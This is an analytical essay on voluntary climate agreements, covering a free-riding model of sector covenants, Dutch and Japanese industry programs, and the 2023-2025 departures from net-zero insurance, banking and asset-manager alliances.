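The utility Xcel Energy missed targets for 2012 and 2017, then in 2018 pledged to cut its emissions by 80% by 2030. PepsiCo moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050. Someone who checked only whether a company had a target would see no change in either case. CDP's records would also omit the 58% of US companies with targets in 2023 that had published them only in their own reports.

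Even when a company meets its target, the target may not be the reason. Suppose a company would emit 100 units without any policy and 70 under a carbon tax. If it is taxed, announces a target of 70 and meets it, the target has not reduced emissions beyond what the tax achieved. Aldy and colleagues show that this is a practical problem, because several companies base their internal carbon prices on taxes or permit prices they already face. The chemical company Dow, for example, uses a price in line with permit prices in the European Union and California. Government goals may also influence the timing of pledges. Net-zero targets became much more common among US companies soon after the Biden administration set a national goal of net zero by 2050, and many companies could have been responding to that goal independently of one another.

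Some companies publicly attach conditions to their climate efforts. The power producer Constellation Energy has promised carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". TotalEnergies said in 2026 that it would not go ahead with a net-zero transition plan because public policies were inadequate. Both conditions concern what governments do, and neither refers to whether competitors are cutting their emissions. Aldy and colleagues don't say how common such conditions are.

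## Sector covenants in the Netherlands and Japan

A covenant is a negotiated agreement between a government and an industry sector that sets a target for the sector as a whole. If the sector falls short, the government can tax or regulate every firm in it, including those that did their share. In the climate programs, by contrast, most companies set their own targets, and a company that missed its target did not hurt its rivals. Economic theory suggests that firms under a covenant will behave quite differently from conditional cooperators, even though each has a direct stake in the others' efforts.

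### Joining only when needed

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled agreements that polluters accept because they expect legislation if they refuse. They found that a government and a single polluter can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that the polluter will generally accept larger cuts in pollution if legislation is more likely. With several polluters, the chance to free ride can make an agreement less likely.

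Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, worked out how many firms would join a voluntary agreement. In their model, a regulator limits the sector's total emissions and threatens every firm with an emissions tax if the sector exceeds the limit. Firms that join divide the necessary cuts equally. Firms that stay out cut nothing and still avoid the tax if the members' cuts are enough to meet the limit.

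Suppose a sector has ten identical firms that emit 20 units each, and the government wants them to cut 100 units between them. Cutting $a$ units costs a firm $a^2/2$. If the sector misses the target, the government will charge 10 for every unit emitted. Each firm would then cut 10 units at a cost of 50 and pay 100 in tax on the other 10, so regulation would cost it 150. If $n$ firms join the agreement and meet the target, each of them pays

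$$c(n) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{100}{n}\right)^2$$

| Members | Cut by each member | Cost to each member | Cheaper than regulation (150)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 200 | No |
| 6 | 16.7 | 139 | Yes |
| 7 | 14.3 | 102 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | Yes |

An agreement among five firms collapses because they would rather pay the tax than meet the target, but six firms prefer the agreement. If one of the six left, the other five would give up and the firm that left would pay 150 instead of 139, so it stays. A seventh firm would pay 102 if it joined, but it pays nothing as long as the six meet the target. If all ten joined, firms could leave one at a time and let the rest meet the target, until only six remained. So six firms join and four free ride.

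In this model, a firm joins because it is needed and leaves when enough others have joined. It would cut 16.7 units if exactly five others joined, and nothing if four or six did. This is the reverse of reciprocity, since in the laboratory's contribution table a conditional cooperator enters larger contributions as the others give more.

A company that refuses to sign until five others have signed could be a conditional cooperator, or it could merely want to know whether its signature will make a difference. The two kinds of firm behave differently only once there are more members than the target requires, when the conditional cooperator stays and the other firm leaves. In the earlier example of the $10 million rule, lawmakers would hold back only if all ten companies joined, so there could never be surplus members, and an observer could not tell the two kinds of firm apart.

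The agreement can also fail to start. A single firm can't cut 100 units, so if nobody else joins, it has no reason to join, and the tax follows. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid this outcome because none of them does better under the tax. But every firm would like to be one of the four outsiders, and the model gives no way to predict which firms will be. Economists have studied similar thresholds in laboratory games where players get a common good only if their contributions cover its cost.

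For the same total cut, a stronger threat of regulation may attract fewer participants, so high participation isn't a sign of a strong threat. If regulation cost each firm 300 instead of 150, five members would be enough, since each would rather pay 200 than 300. If it cost only 60, all ten firms would have to join, because nine members would pay about 62 each. A government with a stronger threat can, however, demand a larger total cut, as Segerson and Miceli found.

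The size of the industry needn't matter much, as Dawson and Segerson (2000) noted in an earlier version. If the sector had 20 firms and the target were 200 units, 12 firms would join, the same share as in the ten-firm example. The cost of running the agreement matters more. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) point out in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* that someone has to enforce even a voluntary agreement. If monitoring cost each member 12 in the ten-firm example, six members would pay 151 each and abandon the agreement, so a seventh would be needed.

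In this model, the sector still meets its target despite free riding, but at a higher cost. Six members spend a total of 833 on their cuts, whereas ten firms sharing the work would spend 500. The industry still prefers the agreement because it would pay 1,500 under the tax.

Dawson and Segerson assume that members cooperate only on emissions, since antitrust law in many countries would forbid them to coordinate output too. They also assume that the government treats the sector as a unit, so firms outside the agreement escape regulation whenever members do. Dutch officials did not exempt outside firms in this way.

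### The Dutch chemical covenant

In 1989 the Dutch government published a National Environmental Policy Plan. With a supplement the following year, it set more than 200 numerical targets. The government divided responsibility for them among seven "target groups", including industry, agriculture and transport, and negotiated with each group because it no longer thought legislation alone would be enough. *Conditions for the success of negotiated agreements* counts more than 70 agreements after 1989.

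The European Environment Agency's *Case Study 4* describes the agreement with the chemical industry. Three ministries, the associations of provinces, municipalities and water boards, the industry association VNCI and 103 companies signed it in 1993 after two and a half years of negotiation. The agreement set numerical targets for 61 pollutants. For example, the sector was to cut its sulfur dioxide emissions to 23% of the 1985 level by 2000, and its airborne benzene emissions to 25%.

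In return, the government promised not to change its requirements unilaterally while the covenant ran, according to *Dutch plan sets environmental targets for chemical industry* in Chemical and Engineering News. Managers were aware of the threat of regulation. One told Chemical Week that the covenant "is better than having new rules from law" (*Dutch chemical producers pledge emissions cuts*).

Sector targets didn't specify what each plant should do, so each company had to write its own environmental plan every four years, covering the next eight. The plan listed the company's emissions and the measures it would take. The authorities that licensed the company's plants had to approve the plan and then based the operating license on it. The company reported its progress every year, and inspectors checked the figures on their regular visits. A committee of officials and industry representatives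 added up the companies' figures to see whether the sector was on course to meet its targets.

Companies with an approved plan got their licenses faster and could time their environmental investments to suit their business, while those that stayed out or didn't comply went through ordinary licensing. Companies that signed still had to meet existing standards and use the best available control technology, even if that took them beyond the covenant's targets.

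VNCI wanted at least 80% of its members to sign. It thought that with fewer, competition from free riders would deter the rest from joining and complying. More than 100 of the 108 members signed or followed the terms without signing, and the covenant covered about 97% of the industry's emissions. Participation would have settled near the 80% minimum if companies had behaved as in Dawson and Segerson's model. A few American-owned plants complied even though their head offices wouldn't let them sign. The few free riders were mostly small companies.

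The licensing rules are the simplest explanation for this high participation. Members got a benefit that outsiders didn't, and outsiders still had to deal with the regulator. Reciprocity may have helped, since VNCI's 80% condition implies that companies cared what their rivals did. But VNCI was worried about competitors with lower costs, which would also have worried a company that cared only about profit.

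The covenant's effect on pollution is less clear. Emissions of all but four of the pollutants fell between 1992 and 1995. To estimate what would have happened without the covenant, the European Environment Agency extended each pollutant's earlier trend to 1995. Emissions were below the trend for 33 of the 61 pollutants, about as many as one would expect if the covenant had changed nothing and emissions had landed above or below the trend by chance.

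The test is crude, though. Airborne benzene had fallen so fast before the covenant, from 697 metric tons in 1985 to 205 in 1992, that continuing the trend would have brought it to zero by 1995, so the actual 144 tons counted as a failure. Releases of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, counted as a success because they fell from 1,779 metric tons to 61, but governments were already phasing CFCs out under the Montreal Protocol. Two years was also a short time for the plans to work, since companies took about a year to write them.

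*Environmental negotiated agreements in the Netherlands* (2009), which draws on the government's official evaluation of the whole covenant system, is generally positive about it. *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance* (Bressers, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) found that the attitudes of company decision makers and attention to keeping costs down explained much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful covenants. If the sectors with willing managers did best, some of their success may be due to the managers rather than the covenant, just as self-selection can affect results for individual firms.

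### Energy savings that would have happened anyway

From 1992 the Dutch government signed long-term energy agreements with individual industrial sectors. It wanted manufacturers to use 19% less energy per unit of output in 2000 than in 1989. According to Farla and Blok, in *Industrial long-term agreements on energy efficiency in the Netherlands*, the agreements covered 72% to 75% of manufacturers' energy use and set targets averaging 18%. By 1997 the sectors were on schedule on average, although more than half were behind. Farla and Blok also found that the sectors' monitoring methods didn't allow objective comparisons, and they recommended independent checks.

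Companies save some energy every year without any agreement, because new equipment usually uses less than the equipment it replaces. In *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?*, Rietbergen, Farla and Blok (2002) estimated how much more companies saved because of the agreements. They examined how the agreements had changed companies' investment decisions and, separately, compared actual savings with a model of what companies would have done otherwise. They concluded that between a quarter and a half of the savings in manufacturing were due to the agreements.

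This is among the better results in the literature for a voluntary program, but it depends heavily on an estimate of what companies would have done on their own, which nobody can observe.

The government and industry were less cautious in their agreement, published as RVO's *Long-Term Agreement on Energy Efficiency* (2008). They credited the earlier agreements with improving energy efficiency by an average of 2% a year over 15 years, well above the national average, and called the approach "more than successful". The new agreement aimed for a 30% improvement between 2005 and 2020. Companies were to achieve 20 percentage points inside their plants and 10 outside, for example by using renewable energy or saving energy elsewhere in the supply chain.

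Each company had to write an energy plan for every plant it enrolled, report on it every year, and adopt certain measures that would pay for themselves, usually within five years. It had to give a sound reason if it planned to improve by less than 2% a year or fell short of its plan. Acceptable reasons included the age of its equipment and the time it needed to introduce a new technique.

The agreement also offered participants regulatory relief. Local authorities promised to take a company's participation into account when deciding how often to inspect it, and to enforce energy rules against companies that stayed out. Ministers promised to try to spare participants any additional national measures on energy or carbon dioxide. The EPA, by contrast, had told American companies that joining 33/50 would not affect enforcement.

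About 1,160 companies had joined by 2012, according to Trinomics, a consultancy that helped evaluate the agreement. Trinomics concluded that these companies were achieving the improvement the agreement called for. But more than half of the savings reported for 2005 to 2011 came from renewable energy, which reduces a factory's use of fossil fuel but not necessarily its total energy use.

The measured improvement also depended heavily on the method. Until 2008 officials measured energy use per unit of product, and afterwards they added up the savings from projects that companies reported. For 2005 to 2013, the old method shows less than half as much improvement as the new one. Much of the gap comes from the recession that began in 2008, because a half-full furnace uses more energy per unit of product, even if the company has just installed a better one. The new method measures effort more fairly,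 but it also counts savings from projects that companies would have carried out anyway.

In 2013 KPMG evaluated a Dutch energy-saving agreement for companies covered by the European Union's emissions trading system. Of the companies that responded, 86% said the agreement was important or very important for carrying out energy-saving projects, but 64% said at least four-fifths of the projects would have gone ahead without it.

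### Measuring companies against the world's best

From 1999, the largest energy users had a different arrangement, called the benchmarking covenant. Companies promised to be among the world's most energy-efficient by 2012, and in return the government agreed not to impose extra national measures on them to save energy or cut carbon dioxide (International Energy Agency, *Energy Efficiency Benchmarking Covenant*, 2017). Nearly all energy-intensive companies in the Netherlands signed. The benchmark was the most efficient 10% of companies in the world, so a company's obligation didn't depend on its Dutch rivals' efforts.

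In an early assessment, *Benchmarking the energy efficiency of Dutch industry*, Phylipsen and colleagues calculated that energy-intensive industries would use about 5% less energy if they matched the most efficient regions. By the covenant's own figures, reported in CE Delft's *Dutch Energy Efficiency Benchmarking Covenant*, participants were on average 3.7% more efficient than the world's best when the covenant began. Both findings may be right, since they used different measures, but on the covenant's measure companies could lose part of their lead and still meet their commitment.

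CE Delft, a Dutch research consultancy, found that these companies improved their efficiency by only half a percent a year between 1999 and 2007. Refineries, metal producers and chemical companies saved less energy than past trends suggested they would have saved without a covenant. CE Delft forecast that participants, who paid energy tax at a reduced rate, would be 0.7% behind the world's best by 2012. An environmental group commissioned the study, and its estimates of what would have happened without the covenant are as uncertain as those of Rietbergen and colleagues. Even so, half a percent a year is a small gain from an agreement that spared companies other measures.

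In 2009 the government and industry amended the covenant and made a new one for companies in the EU's emissions trading system (RVO, 2009). The law now required these companies to hold permits for their carbon dioxide emissions, so the covenant only supplemented binding rules. The covenants on other pollutants were ending at about the same time. Bressers and colleagues cite a June 2010 memo from the environment ministry to parliament about policy after those covenants ended.

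The last two energy agreements ran until 2020. CE Delft's *Ex-post evaluation of energy efficiency covenants MJA3 and MEE* found that they had generally achieved their goals and had cost the government less than other policies. It found no hard evidence that the agreements themselves had improved efficiency, because other factors had also contributed. Companies particularly valued the exchange of knowledge and the sense of togetherness in their industry. CE Delft advised the government not to continue the agreements in their existing form and to look for other ways to share knowledge, such as roadmaps for each sector. European emissions trading already set binding rules for the largest emitters.

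### Japan's sector plans

The Japanese programs of the 1950s, to which Potoski and Prakash trace the idea of voluntary programs, were local. A city or prefecture would agree on pollution limits with an individual factory, as Yokohama did with the operator of a coal-fired power station in 1964. Such an agreement leaves little room for free riding, because a factory can't meet its terms by relying on a neighboring factory's efforts.

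In 1997, shortly before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, launched a Voluntary Action Plan on climate change. Its goal was for the participating manufacturing and energy industries together to emit less carbon dioxide in 2010 than in 1990 (Keidanren, 2003). Keidanren later judged the result by average emissions from 2008 to 2012, the protocol's first commitment period. The 34 industries involved had produced almost half of Japan's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

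Each industry association set its own target and chose how to measure it. According to the *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* by Kiko Network, a Japanese environmental group, some chose total emissions, while others chose energy use, energy efficiency, or emissions per unit of output. An industry can meet a per-unit target while its total emissions rise. If it cuts its emissions per ton of product by 10% but produces 20% more, its total emissions rise by 8%. Kiko Network also complained that Keidanren hadn't disclosed the basis for the targets and that no agreement with the government guaranteed them, although the government counted on the plan in its program for meeting its Kyoto target.

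The main check on industries was an annual review. Each association reported to Keidanren, whose evaluation committee examined how industries collected and combined their data. Government advisory councils also did their own reviews, which eventually covered 41 industries. According to a presentation by the Japanese research institute RITE (2014), industries set more ambitious targets when their results exceeded expectations, and some bought large numbers of emission credits to meet their existing targets.

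By Keidanren's account, the plan was a great success. The 34 industries had promised only to return their emissions to the 1990 level, but their 2008 to 2012 emissions averaged 12.1% below it (Keidanren). The number of participating organizations, including those in transport and services, grew from 36 in 1997 to 61 in 2012, and 29 of the 61 raised their targets. *Keidanren's Committment For Low Carbon Society* (Tezuka 2015) takes this as proof that pledging and reviewing works, and as a model for the Paris Agreement.

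The figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The period included a deep recession, which would have lowered industrial emissions without any plan. An industry can also raise its target without making more effort. If it promises a 10% cut, achieves 15%, and then changes its target to 15%, it has promised nothing beyond what it has already done. The original targets may have been easy, since so many industries could raise them.

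The reviewers weren't entirely independent either, because they were partly assessing their own work. The government appointed a committee of experts to assess the plan comprehensively. According to a presentation on the IEA's website, the committee consisted of current and former chairs of the working groups that oversaw individual industries, together with the head of the group that followed up on the plan, so its members knew the subject well.

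Another presentation on the IEA site argues that Japanese agreements need no penalties, because they help companies find measures that are in their own interest and because companies feel a social responsibility. It also concedes that the plan's additional effect is hard to analyze, since many other policies applied at the same time. *Does the Rate of Participation in the Voluntary Action Plans Matter* (Wakabayashi, 2017) notes that despite the plans' long history, there is little research on whether they worked, especially on individual firms, because data are scarce. I know of no estimate for Japan comparable to Rietbergen and colleagues' figure of a quarter to a half.

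Keidanren designed a successor, the Commitment to a Low Carbon Society, to start in 2013. Japan for Sustainability reports that, before it began, the federation's evaluation committee interviewed 16 industries about how they had set their targets and found all 16 explanations adequate. Because every industry passed, the review put little pressure on any that had an easy target.

Kiko Network's most serious charge is that Keidanren used the plan to argue against stronger climate policies. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that such an argument can work. Kiko Network is an opponent of Keidanren, and the plan can't have been the only reason Japan went without compulsory emissions trading. But Japan didn't introduce it until 29 years after the plan began.

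### From the GX League to compulsory trading

Japan's last voluntary step came in 2023, when the government started an emissions trading system through the GX League, a group of companies committed to what it calls green transformation. The scheme dealt with individual companies instead of industry associations, and each company set its own targets for 2025 and 2030. Companies that beat their targets could earn credits, while those that missed could buy credits or publicly explain why (IEA's *GX*, 2025).

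The program grew from 570 companies at first to more than 700 by 2024, which together produced about 60% of Japan's emissions, according to the industry ministry, METI. Companies chose their own targets and could miss them if they explained why, so joining committed them to very little. Many may also have joined to practice emissions trading, which the government was planning to make compulsory. High participation is therefore poor evidence that companies joined because others did.

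METI said the full system would come with measures to make participation, target setting and achievement fairer and more effective, which suggests it saw shortcomings in the voluntary scheme. In May 2025 parliament passed a law requiring large emitters to take part (AFP's *Japan enacts law obliging big firms to join carbon trading*, 2025). The compulsory phase began on 1 April 2026 and covers companies that directly emit at least 100,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. According to ICAP's *Japan transitions its GX-ETS to the mandatory phase* (2026), that is 300 to 400 companies, far fewer than had volunteered. But they account for roughly 60% of the country's emissions, so leaving out the smaller participants reduces coverage little.

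The government now gives each company a number of allowances, based mainly on industry benchmarks that tighten over time. A company that emits more than its allocation must buy allowances from others or use a limited number of outside credits. If the price rises above 4,300 yen (about $29) per metric ton, the company can pay that amount to the government instead. A company that exceeds its limit by 10,000 metric tons could therefore owe up to 43 million yen (about $290,000), whereas under the voluntary scheme it could publish an explanation and pay nothing.

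The pressure this creates depends on how generous the allocations are. Climate Integrate (2026), a Japanese think tank, points out that the government adds up the companies' allocations instead of starting with a target for total emissions. In April, ICAP expected those figures in autumn 2026 or later. Trading in allowances won't start until autumn 2027 (Eco-Business' *Japan sets 2026 price band for carbon market to steer investment*). A week after the compulsory phase began, S&P Global (2026) found that companies were delaying preparations because they didn't know how many free allowances they would get.

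### Penalties and outsiders

In Dawson and Segerson's model, every company in a sector is penalized if the sector misses its target. The Dutch agreements put more of the pressure on individual companies. A chemical company that ignored its plan could lose its simplified license even if the rest of the sector was on track. The energy agreements were less strict, since a company that fell behind could give a reason, but it was still accountable for its own plants.

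Under Keidanren's plan, the industry association made the promise, and the industry average could conceal a lagging company. Suppose an industry of ten equal companies promises a 5% cut in emissions. If nine cut theirs by 10% and the tenth increases its by 20%, the industry still reports a 7% cut. The nine might press the tenth in private, but the plan gave them no penalty to use, and the published result wouldn't identify the tenth company. An industry that missed its target faced criticism or the cost of buying credits. The government could also have responded with compulsory rules, but companies had little reason to expect them after one industry's failure.

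Companies that stayed out also fared differently in the two countries. In the 2008 energy agreement, Dutch ministers promised to spare only companies that joined from extra national measures, and local authorities promised to enforce the existing rules against those that didn't. This removed most of the reward for free riding, and with it the need for companies to trust one another. In Japan, companies outside the plan benefited as much as members did from the absence of compulsory emissions trading. Industries outside the plan had produced roughly a fifth of the manufacturing and energy sectors' emissions in 1990.

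Since April 2026, large emitters in Japan have had to take part in emissions trading, and each company is responsible for its own emissions regardless of what the rest of its industry does. Its rivals' efforts now affect it mainly through the price of allowances. If they cut their emissions deeply, they will have more allowances to sell and the price will fall, which gives the company a reason to cut less.

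## Departures from the net-zero finance alliances

Most of the evidence so far concerns companies joining a program, but the net-zero finance alliances also provide evidence about what happens when members leave. Insurers, banks and asset managers (firms that invest other people's money) formed separate alliances around 2021 with United Nations backing, and many of the largest members had left by the end of 2025. If members were conditional cooperators, each departure should have made the others less willing to do their share. More members did leave after the first departures, but many of the companies that left also faced pressure from the same American politicians.

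### What members promised

A bank causes far more emissions through the companies it finances than through its own offices, so the Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked for promises about lending and investment. The *NZBA Commitment Statement* (2021), published by the UN Environment Programme's finance arm (UNEP FI), committed members to bringing the emissions they financed into line with net zero by 2050 and a 1.5°C limit on warming. It also committed them to setting targets for 2030 or sooner in the most polluting sectors and reporting their progress every year.

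The statement mentioned no penalty for falling short. The guidelines for setting targets were "comply-or-explain", so a bank could depart from them if it gave a reason. Members signed expecting governments to keep their own climate promises, but they did not make their commitments conditional on rival banks doing the same.

Insurers promised to make the business they insured net zero by 2050, according to ESG Today's *Munich Re Exits Net Zero Insurance Alliance*. Members of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative committed to aligning their portfolios with the same goal.

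Banks joined the alliance quickly, and it had 100 members within nine months (UNEP FI, 2022). By October 2024 it had 144 members in 44 countries, with 41% of the world's banking assets, according to Sustainability Online's *Withdrawal of banks from climate alliances risks eroding public trust*.

### Insurers in 2023

Munich Re, a founding member, left the insurers' alliance in March 2023, citing "material antitrust risks". Zurich and Hannover Re soon followed. Dyson (2023) counted 28 remaining members in late April, including a Canadian insurer that had joined the day after Hannover Re left. AXA, which chaired the alliance, said then that it remained committed. Swiss Re left in May, and SCOR, Allianz and AXA followed within days (Intelligent Insurer's *Allianz, AXA, QBE resign, industry net zero initiative on brink of collapse*). By 7 June the alliance listed 14 members, down from 30 in March.

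No American insurer had ever joined the alliance, but S&P Global found that many of the European companies that left earned a significant share of their premiums in the United States. State attorneys general were alleging that the alliance broke antitrust law, and each state has its own insurance regulator. A European insurer could therefore have a lot to lose from a dispute with a few states.

ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds* reports that the departing insurers all stayed in a sister alliance for asset owners, which covers the money that insurers and pension funds invest. This suggests they objected to a risk specific to insurance and hadn't lost interest in climate goals. A conditional cooperator might also have stayed in the asset-owner alliance because its peers there were staying. But reciprocity can't explain why Munich Re left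 the insurance alliance before any other insurer did.

### The banks leave

Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America had also left by the end of the month (Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025)). Morgan Stanley left on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan on 7 January, so the six largest American banks left within five weeks. In December 2024, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the financial alliances of creating "a climate cartel", according to The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Completes Wall Street's Retreat From Key Cimate Alliance*.

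Four Canadian banks were next to announce their exits, on 17 January, three days before Trump took office (Malay Mail (2025)). Royal Bank of Canada left on 31 January, the last of the country's big banks to go (Bloomberg's *RBC Quits Climate Group as Canadian Banks Follow Wall Street* (2025)). In Japan, Sumitomo Mitsui announced its exit on 4 March (The Japan Times (2025)), and Nomura followed a week later. Mitsubishi UFJ then left too, and the three exits cut the Japanese membership from six to three.

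The alliance still had roughly 130 members when Nomura left (The Japan Times (2025)), so about nine in ten had stayed. But the banks that left held 39% of the alliance's assets, according to Sustainability Online.

The remaining members then loosened the terms. A year earlier they had added a requirement to cover emissions from capital-markets work, such as helping companies issue shares and bonds (UNEP FI's *NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines*). In April 2025 they dropped that requirement. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that the old guidelines said banks "shall" set targets, while the new ones only recommend it. The temperature goal changed from 1.5°C to "well below" 2°C while "striving for" 1.5°C. According to the alliance's chair, 90% of members supported the changes.

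This vote looks more like the decline in laboratory contributions than the exits do, because members that had watched their largest rivals leave stayed in the alliance but agreed to promise less. But they may also have been trying to attract banks back or protect themselves from American politicians. The alliance attributed the change to "changing external circumstances and member needs" (Argus Media), which could cover any of these motives.

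One of the alliance's most committed members left over the vote. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specializes in sustainable lending, quit on the day of the announcement and called the new terms "watered down". It was responding to what its peers had done, but there is no sign that it planned to do less itself.

Large European banks also left despite the easier terms: HSBC in July, Barclays on 1 August and UBS on 7 August. On 27 August the steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with a published framework (UNEP FI (2025)). They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October, although its guidance remained available (Insurance Journal (2025)).

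### A pause and a relaunch for asset managers

The asset managers' initiative had more than 325 members, which managed over $57 trillion (Ballotpedia's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative*). The largest, BlackRock, left in early January 2025. On 13 January the initiative suspended its activities and removed the list of members from its website (Sierra Club's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative to Suspend Activities, Launch Review* (2025)). *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) suggests that the organizers may have wanted to prevent a wave of exits like the one from the banking alliance. During the pause, members didn't need to announce an exit and couldn't easily tell who else had left.

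The initiative relaunched on 25 February 2026 with more than 250 members (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026). It had dropped the commitment to net zero by 2050, and members now set their own targets. They must still report progress each year and publish a plan for carrying out their commitments. According to the new statement, what members can do depends on clients, governments and other companies.

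Few American firms returned. T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management joined through their European and British entities (Insurance Journal, *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance*, 2026), and State Street joined through its European entities. The largest member is UBS Asset Management (ESG Dive), whose parent had left the banking alliance six months earlier.

### Lending before and after the exits

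Members of the banking alliance don't seem to have lent differently from other banks. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used official records of bank loans in Europe and found that banks with net-zero commitments didn't reduce credit to the sectors they had targeted or lend more to renewable energy projects. The banks didn't persuade their customers to change either, since their borrowers were no more likely than others to set climate targets or cut their verified emissions. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

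Sastry and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that the banks that made commitments were the largest and those that already lent most to polluting industries. These banks had the most emissions to cut and the most to gain from appearing to cut them. Committing improved a bank's rating for environmental and social conduct.

In *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*, Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for syndicated loans, which several banks make together. On average, banks shifted these loans away from high-emission industries, but banks with climate commitments did so no more than the others.

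For asset managers, the closest evidence comes from Climate Action 100+, a related coalition of investors that presses large polluters to cut emissions. Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, compared the companies it targeted with similar large emitters. The coalition had no significant effect on the targeted companies' emissions per unit of output. It seemed to lead some to set medium- and long-term targets, but these were mainly companies the coalition had picked at its own discretion, which may have been readier to act anyway. The first 100 companies are a better test, because the coalition chose them only for being the largest emitters. The coalition members' combined stake in the targeted companies grew from 4% to 19.5% between 2017 and 2023, but a larger stake didn't bring significantly larger effects.

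These results make the exits a weaker test of conditional cooperation. If a bank's membership hadn't changed its lending, its departure did not reduce the common effort, and the remaining members had little real contribution to match. They could, however, see whether other banks were still willing to endorse the goal publicly.

Most of the evidence on what banks did after leaving comes from the banks' own climate targets. Wells Fargo dropped its goals for 2030 and 2050, while the other five large American banks still had theirs in March 2025, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. HSBC, Barclays and Royal Bank of Canada said they would continue their climate work. Leaving may have had little effect on lending if membership had not changed it.

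However, a 2026 London School of Economics assessment of 36 of the world's largest banks found that they had lowered their climate ambitions overall in the past three years, and that some had cancelled targets and policies (Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026)). None had set a new 2030 target that year, though this is partly to be expected with 2030 so close. These findings cover the group as a whole, so they can't show whether banks that left an alliance retreated further than banks that stayed.

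### Why they left

American politics explains the order of the exits fairly well. Wall Street banks left first, around the change of administration, and the Canadian banks, some of which have large American businesses, followed within weeks. Some of the American banks also benefited, escaping investigations by Republican state attorneys general after they left the alliance and retreated from other climate policies (ESG Dive).

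The best evidence for the political explanation comes from companies that treated their American and foreign businesses differently. T. Rowe Price and Wellington signed up to the asset managers' initiative in Europe, although they had the same information there as in the United States about which rivals had left. BlackRock had earlier made a similar split, moving its membership of Climate Action 100+ from the parent company to its international arm. A general loss of trust in other members would have affected both sides of the Atlantic. Politics needn't be the whole reason, though, because European clients may care more about climate policy than American ones do.

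Some members stayed, which also suggests that the departures were not a simple chain reaction. Three small American banks were still in the alliance after JPMorgan left (Rives (2025), *With JPMorgan gone, all major US banks have now left global climate alliance*), and two Canadian credit unions stayed when four of the country's biggest banks withdrew (Bickis (2025), *Four of Canada's biggest banks leave climate alliance*). These institutions may have been too small to attract politicians' attention, or committed to the goal whatever others did. They may also not have seen the big banks as their peers, in which case their staying is weaker evidence against reciprocity.

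The best evidence for reciprocity comes from Europe, where the large banks left more than six months after the Wall Street banks. When Barclays withdrew from the Net Zero Banking Alliance, it said that most of the global banks had gone and that the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition" (ESG Today's *Barclays Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025)). No bank linked its exit to the exits of others more directly. But a conditional cooperator would also have reduced its effort, and Barclays announced only that it was giving up its membership. It kept its 2050 goal, its targets for financed emissions and its plan to raise $1 trillion in sustainable finance by 2030.

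Membership may have become less useful, because an alliance without most of the best-known banks offers less prestige and less influence over standards. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* gave another reason for leaving, that the alliance had already helped banks establish their first approach to setting targets. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, because a bank that left for fear of American politicians would have little reason to admit it.

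Exits can also make staying riskier. Suppose politicians plan to pick one of six members for an investigation that would cost it $60 million. Each member's expected loss is $10 million. That rises to $20 million once three have left, and to $60 million for the last remaining member. Members would then follow one another out even if none of them cared how much the others were doing for the climate.

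Share prices are consistent with this but don't prove it. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that, on average, leaving had no clear effect on a bank's own share price, but several exits lowered the share prices of banks still in the alliance. American banks that left tended to do better than other leavers. Investors could have worried about political attacks on the remaining members, or about the cost of keeping a promise that rivals had abandoned.

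Another explanation is that banks left because their promise was about to become expensive to keep. In Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025), a campaigner from the Rainforest Action Network said that detailed transition plans were coming due and that banks everywhere were having second thoughts. This may explain some of the early exits, but it fits HSBC, Barclays and UBS less well, because they left after the alliance had turned its requirements into recommendations.

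Investors seem to have expected at first that the promise would cost banks money. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that founding members' share prices fell by an average of 2% when they joined, while later signings and exits had no significant effect. Together with the lending studies, this suggests that investors initially took the promise seriously but banks never had to act on it. In that case, a bank had little to gain or lose from membership, and even a modest political risk could have been enough to make it leave.

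Profits may also have mattered. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* argues that European banks that sharply cut fossil fuel lending lost the business to other banks and private lenders, and that major banks' loans to oil and gas companies rose to $869 billion in 2024. If a borrower can easily go elsewhere, a bank that refuses the loan gives up income without reducing emissions. Even a bank that cared about the climate would then have reason to refuse only if its rivals did too. It would behave like a conditional cooperator because refusing alone achieves nothing, rather than because it thinks its rivals are being unfair.

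The sequence of exits can't show how much rivals' departures and political pressure each contributed. By mid-January 2025 a Canadian bank had seen six American rivals leave and faced an incoming hostile administration in Washington, and nobody knows what it would have done under only one of these pressures. Banks with little American business would be more informative, since they saw the same departures but had less to fear from American politicians. Some in Southeast Asia reaffirmed their commitments after the alliance closed, according to Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*, but only their later lending can show whether they meant it.

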